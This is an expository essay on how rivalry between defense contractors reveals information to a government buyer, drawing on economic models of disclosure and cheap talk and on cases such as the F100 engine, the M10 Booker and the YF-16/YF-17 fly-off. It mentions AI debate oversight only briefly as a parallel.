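# Competition between rival contractors as a source of information for the buyer

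## What a buyer does not know about the work it buys

A government that orders a new fighter, missile or spacecraft pays for something that does not exist yet. The buyer, meaning the government body that pays for the work and has to judge it, writes down what it needs, chooses a firm, and then pays that firm for years while its engineers design, test and build the thing. The US Department of Defense plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its costliest weapons, and the major programs now take over 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.)

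A contractor knows more about its work than the buyer does. One remedy is to have a second capable firm compete with it, in the hope that competition will reveal information neither firm would have volunteered. How well this works depends a good deal on what the buyer doesn't know.

Pratt and Whitney developed the F100 jet engine for the US Air Force's F-15 fighter. Above all, the Air Force wanted eight pounds of thrust for every pound of engine weight, twice the ratio of the best earlier fighter engines. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, Camm's 1993 study for the research institute RAND, reports that Pratt's engineers noted early in the work that the engine would be expensive to maintain. Air Force officials told them not to worry about that yet. The engine met its thrust target and entered service in 1974, but it was extremely expensive to use and had other troubles.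 According to Camm, when the Air Force asked for a remedy, Pratt pointed out that it had met the specification and had given a warning, and offered to help if the Air Force paid in full.

The official tests of the day required an engine to run at high power and high temperature for 50 hours before test flights and 150 hours before production. These runs were too short to reproduce the wear of a service life. The pilots, who had never had so much thrust, also changed their tactics. They moved the throttle up and down many more times per flight hour than the designers had planned for, which wore the engines out even faster.

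Pratt knew about the maintenance costs, at least roughly, but nobody knew how the pilots would fly. A rival firm might have kept pointing out the maintenance costs until somebody listened. It probably could not have said much about tactics that no pilot had tried.

### Four things a buyer may not know

The most familiar gap in a buyer's knowledge is what the work will cost. The Air Force's Sentinel missile, which is to replace its land-based nuclear missiles, started development in 2020. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that by June 2025 the cost estimate had passed $129 billion, nearly $35 billion more than the initial figure. *Competition in Defense Acquisitions* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Arendt, 2009) cites ten American military aircraft programs that had no competition in production. Their costs grew by 46 percent on average over the original baseline, and only two of the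 ten came in below it. In such cases the contractor often doesn't know the true cost either, so it isn't necessarily hiding anything, though its guess is likely to be better than the buyer's.

A buyer may also not know whether the design can work at all. The Space Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on OCX, a new ground system for controlling GPS satellites, before ending it in April 2026. By then it had little confidence that the program could deliver enough capability in time. Buyers take this risk fairly often. GAO found that 18 of 40 programs that entered the Pentagon's fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies.

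A buyer also does not know how a weapon will perform after years of use, which was the F100's weak point. GAO (2026) looked at 36 reviews of weapons in service and found that the Pentagon had identified critical growth in operating and support costs in 14 of them. A rise of 25 percent over the latest independent estimate is enough to count as critical. GAO estimates that operating and support make up about 70 percent of a system's lifetime cost. Congress nonetheless no longer requires the Pentagon to include critical growth in these costs in its yearly reports.

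Finally, the buyer may have asked for the wrong thing. In 2013 the Army's 82nd Airborne Division wanted a light tank that aircraft could drop by parachute. No tank with the right gun and armor would fit the smaller of the two transport planes, and in 2015 an Army council removed the airdrop requirement, but the Army continued the purchase. The resulting tank, the M10 Booker, weighs 42 tons. When the 101st Airborne Division prepared to receive it, planners calculated that it would crack eight of the 11 bridges at their base. Defense One's *The Army made a tank it doesn’t need and can’t use* (2025) relies largely on Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, who blames a process in which any change to the requirement meant starting again.

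The Booker is a useful example because it came out of a proper contest. The Army paid two firms, General Dynamics and BAE Systems, up to $376 million each to build prototypes (John, *Army's MPF program awards Rapid Prototyping contracts*, 2018). Each firm owed the Army 12 vehicles for testing, and soldiers were to assess them (Congressional Research Service, 2021). General Dynamics won a $1.14 billion order for up to 96 vehicles (U.S. Army, *Army approves Milestone C and awards LRIP contract*, 2022). Three years later the Army ended production (U.S. Army, *Army to cease procurement of M10 Booker Combat Vehicles*, 2025). The contest could help the Army choose between two vehicles, but it did not correct the requirement both firms were trying to meet. A firm hoping to win a billion-dollar order has little reason to argue that the buyer should not place it.

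### The stages of a purchase

Large purchases go through roughly the same stages, though the names change with each reform and the stages often overlap.

| Stage | What happens | What the buyer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The buyer writes down what the product must do | What users say they need, and whether it seems possible |
| Proposals | Firms submit designs, plans and prices | What each firm promises, and at what price |
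| Prototype | One or more firms build working versions | Whether the main idea works, over a short period of use |
| Full-scale development | A firm turns the chosen design into a product ready for manufacture | Whether the parts work together, what development really costs, how long components last in simulated use |
| Production | The firm makes the product in quantity | The cost of each unit, and whether quality holds up |
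| Service | The forces operate and repair it | Real wear, real upkeep, and whether it was the right thing to buy |

The buyer makes its biggest choice early in this sequence, near the top of the table, before it learns most of what it needs to know. Gansler and colleagues observe that firms usually compete fiercely for the development contract, which generally goes to whichever firm promises the most capability for the least money. The buyer then typically depends on that one firm to develop, produce and support the weapon, often for decades.

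Buyers can make this worse. The Navy committed to six Constellation-class frigates, under contract options worth over $3.4 billion, before the basic and functional design was complete. In November 2025 it announced that it was stopping work on four of them. GAO complains that programs pass early reviews on "paperwork and promises". Some of the optimism comes from buyers as well as firms. Camm found that the program office, the buyer's team for running a purchase, tends to understate cost and overstate performance at the start because it is competing with other programs for money.

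Buyers can also use tests to learn sooner how a product will perform. After its bad experiences in the early 1970s, the Air Force began testing engines on the ground by putting them through the throttle movements of a working life, leaving out the steady cruising that does little damage. Under its newer scheme, an engine had to survive about half its expected life in this test before low-rate production, and a full life before full-rate production. The Air Force did not need a rival contractor for this, but it did need to know which test to ask for.

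### Contracts and the choice of a winner

The buyer scores proposals and picks a winner in a process called source selection. Besides price, the buyer usually considers factors such as technical quality and a firm's past record, and it may pay more for a better product.

The contract then settles who pays when the estimate turns out wrong. Suppose a firm expects a job to cost $100 million and it costs $130 million. Under a fixed-price contract at $105 million, the firm loses $25 million. Under a cost-plus contract with a fee of $5 million, the buyer pays $135 million, provided the costs are allowable. If the job costs less than expected, the firm keeps the saving under a fixed-price contract, and the buyer keeps it under a cost-plus contract. The fee can also vary. Under the cost-plus-award-fee contract for improving the F100, the Air Force decided twice a year how large a fee Pratt had earned,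 using very broad guidelines.

A fixed price partly solves the buyer's cost problem, because the contractor bears the overrun. It can also inform the buyer, since a firm that privately expects trouble should ask for more money or refuse the terms. But development work produces surprises, and Camm notes that each one gives either side a chance to reopen the deal. He expects a firm with an experienced team to benefit from such surprises when it faces an inexperienced program office. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer sees what the firm spent but not what the work should have cost.

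### Five ways a rival can inform the buyer

A buyer dealing with one firm can compare the product only with the specification and the firm's own account of it. A second firm gives the buyer another point of comparison.

The simplest way for a buyer to learn from competition is to pay two firms to build working versions and test both under the same conditions, which is called competitive prototyping. If one aircraft shakes at high speed and the other does not, the maker of the first can no longer claim that the shaking is unavoidable. Such tests are good at exposing designs that do not work, but they are much less useful for judging durability, because a few hundred hours of flying cannot show how an aircraft will hold up over twenty years.

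A competing bid gives the buyer a second estimate of the cost from people who know the trade. But if one firm asks for $100 million and another for $160 million, the buyer learns only that they disagree. The low bidder may have a better method, may have misunderstood the job, or may be planning to recover the difference later.

Parallel production means that two firms make the same item, or two items that do the same job, at the same time. The buyer must first pay to set up the second factory, but it can then track both firms' prices and defects year after year, and this record is harder to fake than a proposal.

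Once both products are in use, the buyer also has two service records, which are the most direct evidence about performance over time but come very late. A squadron's repair bills may show that one engine needs half as much work as another, but by then the Air Force owns hundreds of each. Differences in how pilots use the engines can also make the comparison less reliable.

Finally, a losing firm can complain that the winner's promises are unrealistic or that the buyer broke its own rules in choosing. The loser understands the technology and has a strong reason to look for mistakes, including mistakes by the buyer that the winner is unlikely to want to point out. It has just as strong a reason to exaggerate, so someone has to be able to check the complaint.

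In each case the information comes out because the two firms want opposite things, a condition economists have studied in formal models of disclosure. There is much less reason to expect disclosure when the firms want the same thing, as when two bidders for a tank both want the Army to buy a tank.

### Information and bargaining power

People who praise competition in defense buying usually do so for reasons other than the information it gives the buyer. Gansler and colleagues list efficiency, innovation, quality and performance as its benefits, but not information. A rival pushes prices down, makes both firms work harder, and gives the buyer an alternative if one of them fails. These benefits would be worth having even if the buyer already knew everything about the work. Conversely, a buyer that could not switch suppliers might still learn a lot from a rival's test results.

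When a rival appears and the first firm improves, it is often hard to tell whether the buyer learned something or the firm simply became afraid of losing orders. In the engine case, Camm attributes the change mostly to fear. Once General Electric offered an alternative to the F100, the Air Force gained bargaining power and could get contract changes that it would previously have had to pay for.

Camm reports one effect of the competition that seems to have been almost entirely informational. The Air Force asked both firms for warranties on their engines, which forced them to reveal fairly clearly how they expected the engines to perform in service. Participants told him that the firms would have designed the same engines without the warranties. If they were right, the benefit was what the Air Force learned while choosing. This account relies on participants' recollections, and Camm says that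 nobody could offer quantitative or detailed evidence of the competition's effects.

In practice, a buyer needs both information about what it is buying and another supplier it could use. Knowing that a supplier's price is too high does not help much if nobody else makes the product. A threat to switch will not worry the supplier much if it suspects that the buyer cannot tell which product is better.

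The central question about rivalry as a source of information is whether it replaces the buyer's expertise or depends on it. The engine case gives some support to both answers. Competition reduced the monitoring the Air Force had to do. But both firms resisted the intensive use of a design method in which engineers assume that every part can fail and work out how and when. Air Force officials believed that the firms had a strong incentive to resist durability, since they also sold the spare parts. Both rivals took the same position on the method, and Camm thinks competition alone would probably not have secured its full use if the Air Force had not already understood it.

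The same question comes up in AI safety, where researchers have proposed oversight by debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge decides. The question already matters in practice to weapons buyers, because most of the programs GAO surveyed in 2026 said they were not replacing the acquisition staff they had lost. If rivalry can substitute for expertise, those programs could make up some of the loss by running more contests; otherwise, they will get less out of the contests they already run.

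## Why opposed interests can bring out the truth

A firm that sells to a government can usually keep quiet about a fault more safely than it can lie about one. Economists' models of disclosure assume an extreme version of this difference, in which the seller can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Everything the firm says is then a verifiable claim, which the buyer can check without trusting the firm. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently suspicious buyer may not need a rival firm to learn the truth.

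### One seller and a suspicious buyer

Suppose a radar maker has measured the range of its new radar. The result is 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 miles, and all five look equally likely to the buyer. The buyer will pay more for a longer range and knows that the firm has a test report.

If every firm in this position withheld its report, the buyer would expect a range of 60 miles, the average. A firm with a 100-mile radar would do better to show its report. Once the buyer expects that, it can infer that a silent firm's radar reaches 80 miles at most, and the average for silent firms falls to 50. So the 80-mile firm shows its report too, which lowers the average to 40. The 60-mile firm then has a reason to show its report, and after it the 40-mile firm. Only the 20-mile firm has nothing to gain from doing so, and by then the buyer correctly infers its range from its silence.

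Economists call this unraveling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version for a salesman who holds any number of facts about a product. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he will never give a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy must be right on average. Since the buyer never underrates a product, he can't overrate one either.

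The process does not start if the buyer is naive. Suppose the buyer infers nothing from a firm's silence and still expects a range of 60 miles. The firms with ranges of 80 and 100 miles show their reports, but the firms with 20 and 40 do not, so the buyer pays for 60 miles and may get 20.

Suspicion also works less well when the buyer is unsure what the firm knows. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A real firm may say that it never ran the test, and sometimes this is true. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give the estimate that a rational buyer should form on hearing nothing:

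estimate after silence = [(1 − p) × prior + p × F × H] / [(1 − p) + p × F]

Here p is the chance that the firm has a result, "prior" is what the buyer believed beforehand, F is the share of results bad enough to hide, and H is the average of those hidden results. Suppose the radar has an even chance of meeting its specification, and a test could revise that chance to anything from 0 to 100 percent, with every value equally likely. If there is an even chance that the firm has run the test, the formula implies that it will hide any result below about 41 percent. If the buyer is 90 percent sure that the firm has run it, the firm can hide only results below about 24 percent. So a buyer who knows which tests a competent firm would have run can infer more when the firm reports nothing.

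Milgrom also looks at a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. If the firm has ten test results and the buyer has time for three, the firm can report its best three.

### Adding a rival

Few buyers are this suspicious or know this much about what a firm has in its files. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when competition can make up for that. They considered an unsophisticated decision-maker, who takes reports at face value and doesn't consider what a party might have left out.

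Competition alone does not generally lead such a buyer to the decision a fully informed buyer would make, but it does under four assumptions. Every competing party knows the relevant facts. Each may withhold evidence but not falsify it, and each can prove the whole truth. Whatever the facts are, for every wrong decision the buyer might make, at least one party would prefer the fully informed decision.

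Suppose the buyer is about to choose wrongly. If some party prefers the right choice and can bring it about by presenting the proof, it will do so. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) states the condition more briefly: in each state of the world, some sender wants that state to be known. The buyer must be able to recognize a proof, but it doesn't have to know the odds or guess at anybody's motives.

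In this example, Firm A and Firm B each offer a radar worth $130 million to the buyer if it works. There is a one-in-five chance that A's radar has a cooling defect that would cost the buyer $40 million to repair. A knows whether its radar has the defect. B's radar is sound.

| Radar | Worth to buyer | Price | Repairs | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | $130m | $100m | $0 | $30m |
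| A, defective | $130m | $100m | $40m | −$10m |
| B | $130m | $115m | $0 | $15m |

A buyer that knows the odds but hears nothing more expects to gain $22 million from A, so it buys from A. If the defect is there, the buyer is $25 million worse off than if it had bought from B. Since this happens one time in five, the average loss from not knowing is $5 million.

Now suppose B knows about the defect and has a record of overheating that the buyer's engineers can reproduce. B shows the buyer this record to win the contract, and the buyer avoids the loss. If A's radar is sound, B has nothing to show, and the buyer rightly chooses A. Even a buyer who had never considered that A might be hiding something would choose correctly in both cases.

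B helps the buyer only if B knows of the defect and gains from exposing it, and the buyer can check the evidence. Any of these conditions can be missing in a real contest.

### When the rival does not know

If B has only an even chance of knowing about the defect, the unsuspecting buyer loses $2.5 million on average, half the original $5 million. If B never knows, the average loss is again $5 million. No rival could have warned the Air Force how pilots would handle the F100's throttle, because nobody knew.

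This is a demanding condition for weapons, because each firm mostly has evidence about its own product. Gentzkow and Kamenica show how much this can matter with an example of two drug companies. Each drug has a 20 percent chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. Each company decides whether to let patients learn how well its own drug would work for them. The payoffs are shares of all patients:

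| | Company 2 silent | Company 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 silent** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **Company 1 discloses** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. A single owner of both drugs would disclose everything, so in this case competition reduces what patients learn. But if each company could also disclose the facts about the other's drug, either could raise its share from 25 to 40 percent by doing so, and patients would learn everything. A contest in which bidders describe only their own products is closer to the case where both companies stay silent, unless the buyer tests both products itself.

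B may also have to search for the defect, which costs money. Suppose B would make $10 million on the contract, and a thorough search would always find the defect if it existed. The search is worth $2 million to B and $5 million to the buyer. If it costs $3 million, B won't do it, even though it is worth more than that to the buyer.

The buyer could instead hire a neutral investigator. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, compared this with hiring two advocates for opposite sides when the employer cannot observe effort and can tie pay only to the final decision. They found that the advocates either produce more information or cost less than the neutral investigator.

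Suppose the buyer will keep its old radar unless the evidence favors a switch to A or to B, and a search for evidence on either side has a 50 percent chance of success. An investigator who gets a bonus if the buyer switches has a 50 percent chance of earning it by searching on one side. Searching on both sides leaves that chance at 50 percent, because a quarter of the time both searches succeed and the findings cancel out, so the investigator gains nothing from the second search. A bonus for keeping the old radar would be worse, since the investigator could collect it without searching at all.

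With two advocates, each gets a bonus only if the buyer switches to that advocate's side. If both search, each gets the bonus a quarter of the time, and an advocate who doesn't search never gets it, so both have a reason to search. Each also has a reason to hide any unfavorable evidence they find, and the buyer then depends on the other advocate to find it.

### When the rival would rather keep quiet

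Two firms can compete hard for a contract and still both want to hide the same information from the buyer. Suppose the buyer plans to split the order equally between A and B, and both radars contain the same faulty cooling part. The buyer would lose $10 million on a full order from A and $25 million on one from B, so it would lose $17.5 million on the split order and would do better to buy nothing. B knows this, but it would lose its half of the order if it exposed the fault. The two bidders for the Army's light tank were in a similar position regarding the requirement.

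Firms can also discourage each other from revealing information without any agreement. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when firms can respond to one another, each may withhold something it would like the buyer to know, because revealing it would prompt the others to reveal more. If A and B each know of a different fault in the other's product, both may decide not to mention the faults.

Disclosure can be costly, for instance when the proof contains a trade secret. Kartik and colleagues show that a second informant can then leave even a rational buyer worse off, including when the two informants have opposite interests. If a firm with moderately good evidence stays silent, the buyer will think less of its product than the evidence warrants. A lone firm might accept the cost of disclosure to correct that. But when another informed party is about to speak, the firm expects that party's evidence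 to move the buyer closer to the truth on average. The firm therefore gains less from disclosing and is more likely to stay silent, so the buyer learns less from it.

The effect reverses when hiding evidence costs money. In January 2015 the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A firm that risks such a fine hides evidence only if silence leaves the buyer with a better opinion of its product than the evidence would. It expects another party's evidence to lower that opinion. This makes hiding less attractive, so in this model an extra informant always helps the buyer. If neither disclosing nor hiding costs anything, a firm discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone. These results assume that each party has separate evidence and that the buyer, unlike the one in Milgrom and Roberts' model, reasons correctly about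 silence.

### When the buyer cannot check

In the two-radar example, if B has no record to show, only its word, it will say that A's radar is defective whether or not it is. A buyer that believes this always buys from B, and four times out of five it gives up $15 million. Its average loss is $12 million, more than twice what it would lose by listening to nobody.

If the buyer can settle the question with a $2 million test, it loses only the price of the test. B has helped by telling the buyer to look at the cooling system. But the buyer also needs a laboratory and people who can read the results.

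Economists call claims made without expense or proof "cheap talk". Often the question is one of degree, such as how much to spend on armor, and an expert who wants to spend somewhat more than the buyer does may still say something useful. But the buyer cannot fully believe the expert, who would inflate exact figures if the buyer trusted them.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, ask whether a buyer who consults one biased expert gains by then consulting a second. If both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting one. Consulting both always helps if their biases are opposed, though a single round never reveals the whole truth. An extended debate in which the experts can rebut each other may reveal it. This result is relevant to debate between AI systems.

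Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, note that two senders who have identical information and report simultaneously are enough for an equilibrium with full disclosure in many settings, even with cheap talk. But Battaglini (1999), in a draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that when the question has only one dimension, such equilibria depend on implausible beliefs and fail if the experts have even a tiny chance of being mistaken. Adding experts does not necessarily help, because in the model of *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) the listener cannot learn the whole truth even from arbitrarily many senders.

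Experts with opposite biases are not always the best choice. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that the decision-maker prefers two experts with equal biases, so the case for opposed experts depends partly on how the decision-maker uses their advice.

Battaglini's main result concerns questions with more than one dimension. One of his examples is the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Environmental groups talked about health and car makers talked about jobs, and the House learned a good deal from two lobbies it could not have trusted separately.

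The method is to ask each expert only about the trade-off on which its interest matches the buyer's. Suppose the buyer must set one budget for engine power and another for electronics. Each number below is a budget's deviation from the right amount, so the buyer's best outcome is (0, 0). Firm 1 wants the outcome to be as close as possible to (2, 1), which is 2 units too much for power and 1 unit too much for electronics.

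Now let Firm 1's report affect only one thing: whether the buyer takes t units away from power and adds 2t units to electronics. The outcome is then (−t, 2t). Its squared distance from Firm 1's favorite is

(2 + t)² + (1 − 2t)² = 5 + 5t²

which is smallest when t = 0. Firm 1 can do no better on this trade-off than to give the buyer what the buyer wants, so it has no reason to lie. The buyer asks Firm 2 about another trade-off, chosen to suit Firm 2's bias in the same way, and the two answers together settle both budgets.

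In the published version, Battaglini (2002) stresses that this can work however large the conflict of interest, provided the firms' biases point in different but not opposite directions. If Firm 2's favorite were (−2, −1), the exact opposite of Firm 1's, both firms would be honest about the same trade-off and the buyer would learn nothing reliable about the rest. Exactly opposed firms are ideal when the buyer can check their evidence, but they are the wrong pair here. The buyer must also know each firm's bias well enough to choose the right questions, and both firms must know the truth. A program office that has dealt with two contractors for years might manage a rough version of this, but a new one would probably struggle.

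### Comparing firms that make no claims

A buyer can also learn from a rival that says nothing about anybody. If two firms do similar work, the costs of one are evidence about what the other's costs ought to be. Andrei Shleifer worked out this idea in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), with regulated monopolies in mind, such as utilities that each serve a different town. The regulator doesn't know how far a firm could cut its costs, but it can see what similar firms spend. It therefore sets each firm's price at the average unit cost of all the others:

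pᵢ = (sum of cⱼ over all firms j other than i) / (N − 1)

where pᵢ is the price that firm i receives, cⱼ is the unit cost of firm j, and N is the number of firms. With two firms, each receives the other's cost. If one makes a missile for $1.0 million and the other for $1.2 million, the first earns $200,000 on each missile and the second loses $200,000.

Each firm's price depends on the other firms' costs, not its own, so it keeps every dollar it saves and has no reason to exaggerate its costs to the regulator. Shleifer adds a lump-sum payment that likewise depends on what the other firms spend on reducing costs. He shows that identical firms will then cut costs as far as is worthwhile, even though the regulator does not know how far that is.

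The formula works only if the missiles are identical. If the second missile costs more because it has a better seeker, the formula underpays its maker. Shleifer suggests correcting for differences that the regulator can observe, but then somebody has to know which differences matter and by how much. The formula also fails if the firms collude. If both let their costs rise to $1.5 million, each receives $1.5 million, and the buyer can't detect the increase by comparing their costs.

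## Fighter fly-offs from the Lightweight Fighter to the Joint Strike Fighter

A fly-off is a form of competitive prototyping in which pilots fly both firms' prototype aircraft and the buyer chooses partly on the results. The Pentagon went back to this method in the early 1970s, after it had chosen several expensive weapons from written proposals and regretted it.

Boeing and General Dynamics competed for the F-111 fighter-bomber with written designs. The Air Force repeatedly preferred Boeing's, but Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, overruled it and chose General Dynamics, partly because that firm's cost estimates looked more believable (Lorell 2003, *The U.S. Combat Aircraft Industry 1909-2000*). Nobody could check either firm's estimates against an aircraft. The F-111 was supposed to save the Pentagon about $1 billion but lost about that much, according to *Combat Relevant Task*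 (Scrogham 2014), a history written for the Air Force's test center.

In 1969 President Nixon and his defense secretary appointed a panel to examine how the Pentagon bought weapons. The panel objected to contracts that covered development and production together, because these committed the government to buying a weapon before anyone had tested it. It recommended competitive prototypes instead. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, already favored an approach he called "fly before you buy". In the summer of 1971 he announced $200 million for prototypes, and the first project he approved was a small, cheap fighter.

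A buyer can follow Packard's principle with only one contractor, by flying that firm's prototype before buying the aircraft. That way, the Air Force could have learned much of what its fly-offs revealed for less money.

### How test flights become evidence

The buyer first has to decide what the aircraft must do. For the Lightweight Fighter, the Air Force specified a single combat mission. The aircraft had to carry full internal fuel, two missiles and 500 rounds of ammunition. At 30,000 feet it had to make four turns at Mach 0.9 and three at Mach 1.2, then accelerate from Mach 0.9 to Mach 1.6. After using its missiles and half its ammunition, it had to climb, cruise for 500 nautical miles, and have enough fuel left to circle at sea level for 20 minutes.

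The turns had to be "sustained", meaning that the aircraft could not lose speed or height while making them. The idea came from energy-maneuverability theory, which an Air Force major, John Boyd, and a mathematician, Thomas Christie, had developed to compare fighters. Its main quantity is specific excess power:

P = V × (T − D) / W

Here V is speed, T is thrust, D is drag and W is weight. Suppose a fighter weighs 20,000 pounds and flies at 900 feet per second, with 12,000 pounds of thrust and 8,000 pounds of drag. Its excess power is 900 × (12,000 − 8,000) / 20,000, or 180 feet per second. The pilot can use this to climb at 180 feet per second or to speed up. A hard turn increases drag. Once drag reaches 12,000 pounds, the excess power is zero, and the pilot cannot turn any harder without losing speed or height.

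The fuel limit made the test harder because a very powerful engine would help with the turns but might burn too much fuel for the aircraft to complete the cruise.

The buyer also has to decide who flies. Lieutenant Colonel James Rider, who directed the tests, met the two contractors and planned 300 hours of flying, flight by flight. Company pilots, Air Force test pilots and combat pilots from Tactical Air Command were to share the hours equally, which let the Air Force check a company pilot's impressions against those of its own pilots. By the end of June 1974, company pilots had made 49 of the YF-16's 102 flights.

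Each aircraft had its own test team, and most members never worked on the other aircraft. Rider and one combat pilot flew both. Engineers agreed on measurement methods with the two firms beforehand, without passing one firm's data to the other. Late in the program, Rider used tanker aircraft to keep the prototypes in the air so that both could fly the same tasks on the same day. This removed weather differences, which affect thrust and drag.

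The buyer then has to use the flight results to predict how an aircraft that the firm has not built yet will perform. Engineers used a computer model of each fighter's performance to judge it against the mission. They also compared their measurements with the firm's forecasts, which gave the Air Force some idea of how far to trust the firm's other forecasts.

Source selection officials weigh the flight tests together with cost, risk and the written proposal. Rider and his colleague, who between them had directed the tests and flown both aircraft, each got five minutes to brief the officials.

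The three main American contests since then varied a good deal in scale. The amounts below are in the money of the time.

| | YF-16 and YF-17 | YF-22 and YF-23 | X-32 and X-35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main flying | 1974 | 1990 | 2000–2001 |
| Choice | January 1975 | April 1991 | October 2001 |
| Aircraft | Two from each firm | Two from each team | Two from each team |
| Contracts | About $38 million each | About $691 million each | Over $2 billion in total |
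| Flying time | About 376 and 276 hours | About 92 and 65 hours | Over 100 flights each, many of them short |
| Winner | General Dynamics (YF-16) | Lockheed (YF-22) | Lockheed Martin (X-35) |

### The YF-16 against the YF-17

Five firms answered the Air Force's request for a lightweight fighter in 1972. The Air Force limited each proposal to 50 pages of technical data and 10 pages on cost, and in April it chose General Dynamics and Northrop to build prototypes. General Dynamics' YF-16 had one F100, the engine used in the F-15, while Northrop's YF-17 had two smaller engines from General Electric.

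The Lightweight Fighter program was not officially a contest at first, and the Air Force did not promise to buy either aircraft. James Schlesinger, then the secretary of defense, turned it into a contest in April 1974. Several European governments wanted to replace their old fighters and needed an early decision. The YF-16 had first flown in January, when it began to rock during a fast taxi run and the pilot decided that taking off was safer than stopping. Northrop's YF-17 did not fly until June. Northrop therefore had much less time to find and fix problems, so the contest compared the firms' schedules as well as their designs.

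The Air Force announced its choice of the YF-16 on January 13, 1975. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Legacy of the Lightweight Fighter Competition* (2016) quotes Air Force Secretary John McLucas as saying that the YF-16 was better in agility, acceleration, turn rate and endurance. Only the YF-16 could complete the whole combat mission. The pilots' verdict was more mixed. Rider found the YF-17 much easier to fly, and the YF-16 could go out of control when it rolled with its nose at a steep angle to the airflow.

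The Air Force also learned that the YF-16 did better than General Dynamics had predicted, while the YF-17 missed some of Northrop's predictions. It could not have known this from the proposals. Both firms had submitted models for wind-tunnel tests and had sensible engineering reasons for their predictions.

The Air Force would have discovered the YF-16's most alarming fault even if Northrop had never entered the contest. Five or six times, the engine dropped to idle and stopped responding to the throttle. Rider had to land on a dry lakebed without useful power. Engineers eventually traced the problem to aluminum shavings left in the fuel control during manufacture.

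The Air Force could have learned that the YF-16 met the requirement by testing it alone, since the mission was a fixed standard. The YF-17 helped the Air Force judge how demanding that standard was. When a very good fighter from an experienced firm fell short of it, the Air Force could be more confident that the test was not easy.

The contest did not make both firms open about their own aircraft. Rider recalled that General Dynamics' pilots discussed each flight with the Air Force, but that Northrop's gave vague reports and saved their real comments for private company meetings. Northrop's test group was part of its marketing department. The disclosure models predict roughly this uneven openness. Northrop's vagueness mattered less than it might have because the Air Force's own pilots were flying the aircraft.

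Rivalry may even have deprived the Air Force of some information. One of its test pilots criticized the YF-16's control stick, which sensed the force of the pilot's hand but did not move. He was so vocal that General Dynamics doubted he could be fair, and a general removed him. After the evaluations, the designers gave the stick a little movement so that pilots could feel what they were doing.

Other things became clear only later. The prototypes had a gun and could fire simple missiles, but they lacked a full weapon system. The F-16 gradually grew into a much heavier fighter-bomber, and Lorell repeats a claim that it gained a pound for every day since its first flight. During later tests, pilots playing the enemy could spot the F-16 from far away because its nose cone was black, so the Air Force had the cone painted gray.

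### The Navy chooses the losing aircraft

Congress hoped one lightweight fighter would serve both the Air Force and the Navy, so it canceled the Navy's own project and told the Navy to adapt the Air Force's choice. Before the Air Force chose, a government lawyer predicted in a memo, now in the Ford Library, that it would pick the plane it liked best and that the two services would not end up sharing a fighter. A week after the Air Force decided, Aviation Week (1975) reported that the Navy was leaning toward a carrier version of the F-16. But on May 2 the Navy chose a version of the YF-17, which became the F/A-18.

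The Navy was buying for a different purpose. According to *NACF LTV Award Protest*, the Navy gave performance and cost equal weight and put similarity to the Air Force's fighter third. It rejected three designs based on the F-16 because of their combat performance and unsuitability for carriers. It also preferred two engines, since a pilot who loses one over the ocean has a better chance of getting back to the ship. The flights had given some support to the Navy's view, as the YF-17 handled well at low speed and its engines were almost trouble-free.

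The same test program helped the Air Force choose the YF-16 and the Navy choose the F/A-18, a descendant of the YF-17. The measurements alone could not settle which aircraft was better, because that depended on whether it had to land on a runway or a carrier. The second prototype proved valuable as the basis for a Navy fighter, a use the Air Force had not planned.

The Navy, however, did not fly the F/A-18 before buying it. *F-18 Navy Air Combat Fighter* (1976), from the Senate Appropriations Committee, records an October 1975 hearing at which Senator Daniel Inouye complained that nobody could have tested the plane because nobody had built one. His complaint was fair, because McDonnell Douglas, which took over the lead from Northrop, changed the YF-17 so much that one of its engineers later described the result as a new airplane from the ground up.

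At the same hearing, Senator Lawton Chiles proposed spending about $15 million more to keep both fighters available to both services for a year. He argued that Congress would have firmer cost figures by then. He compared this to paying $1 in poker to see a hand before taking a $100 pot, and admitted he had not found anybody else who liked the idea. The Navy objected that any delay would leave it short of fighters.

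Inouye put the price of 800 aircraft at about $7.8 billion in 1975 dollars. GAO's *Status of the F-18 Naval Strike Fighter Program* (1977) put the program cost for the same number of aircraft at about $13 billion. Inflation probably explains part of the difference, but the fly-off had not given the Navy a reliable price for the aircraft it was actually going to buy.

### The YF-22 against the YF-23

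In 1981 the Air Force began looking for a successor to the F-15. It wanted a fighter that would be hard to detect on radar and could fly faster than sound for long periods. Seven firms submitted serious proposals, and in October 1986 the Air Force chose Lockheed and Northrop to lead competing teams. Each team built two prototypes, one with Pratt and Whitney engines and one with General Electric engines, so the Air Force could compare the engines as well as the aircraft.

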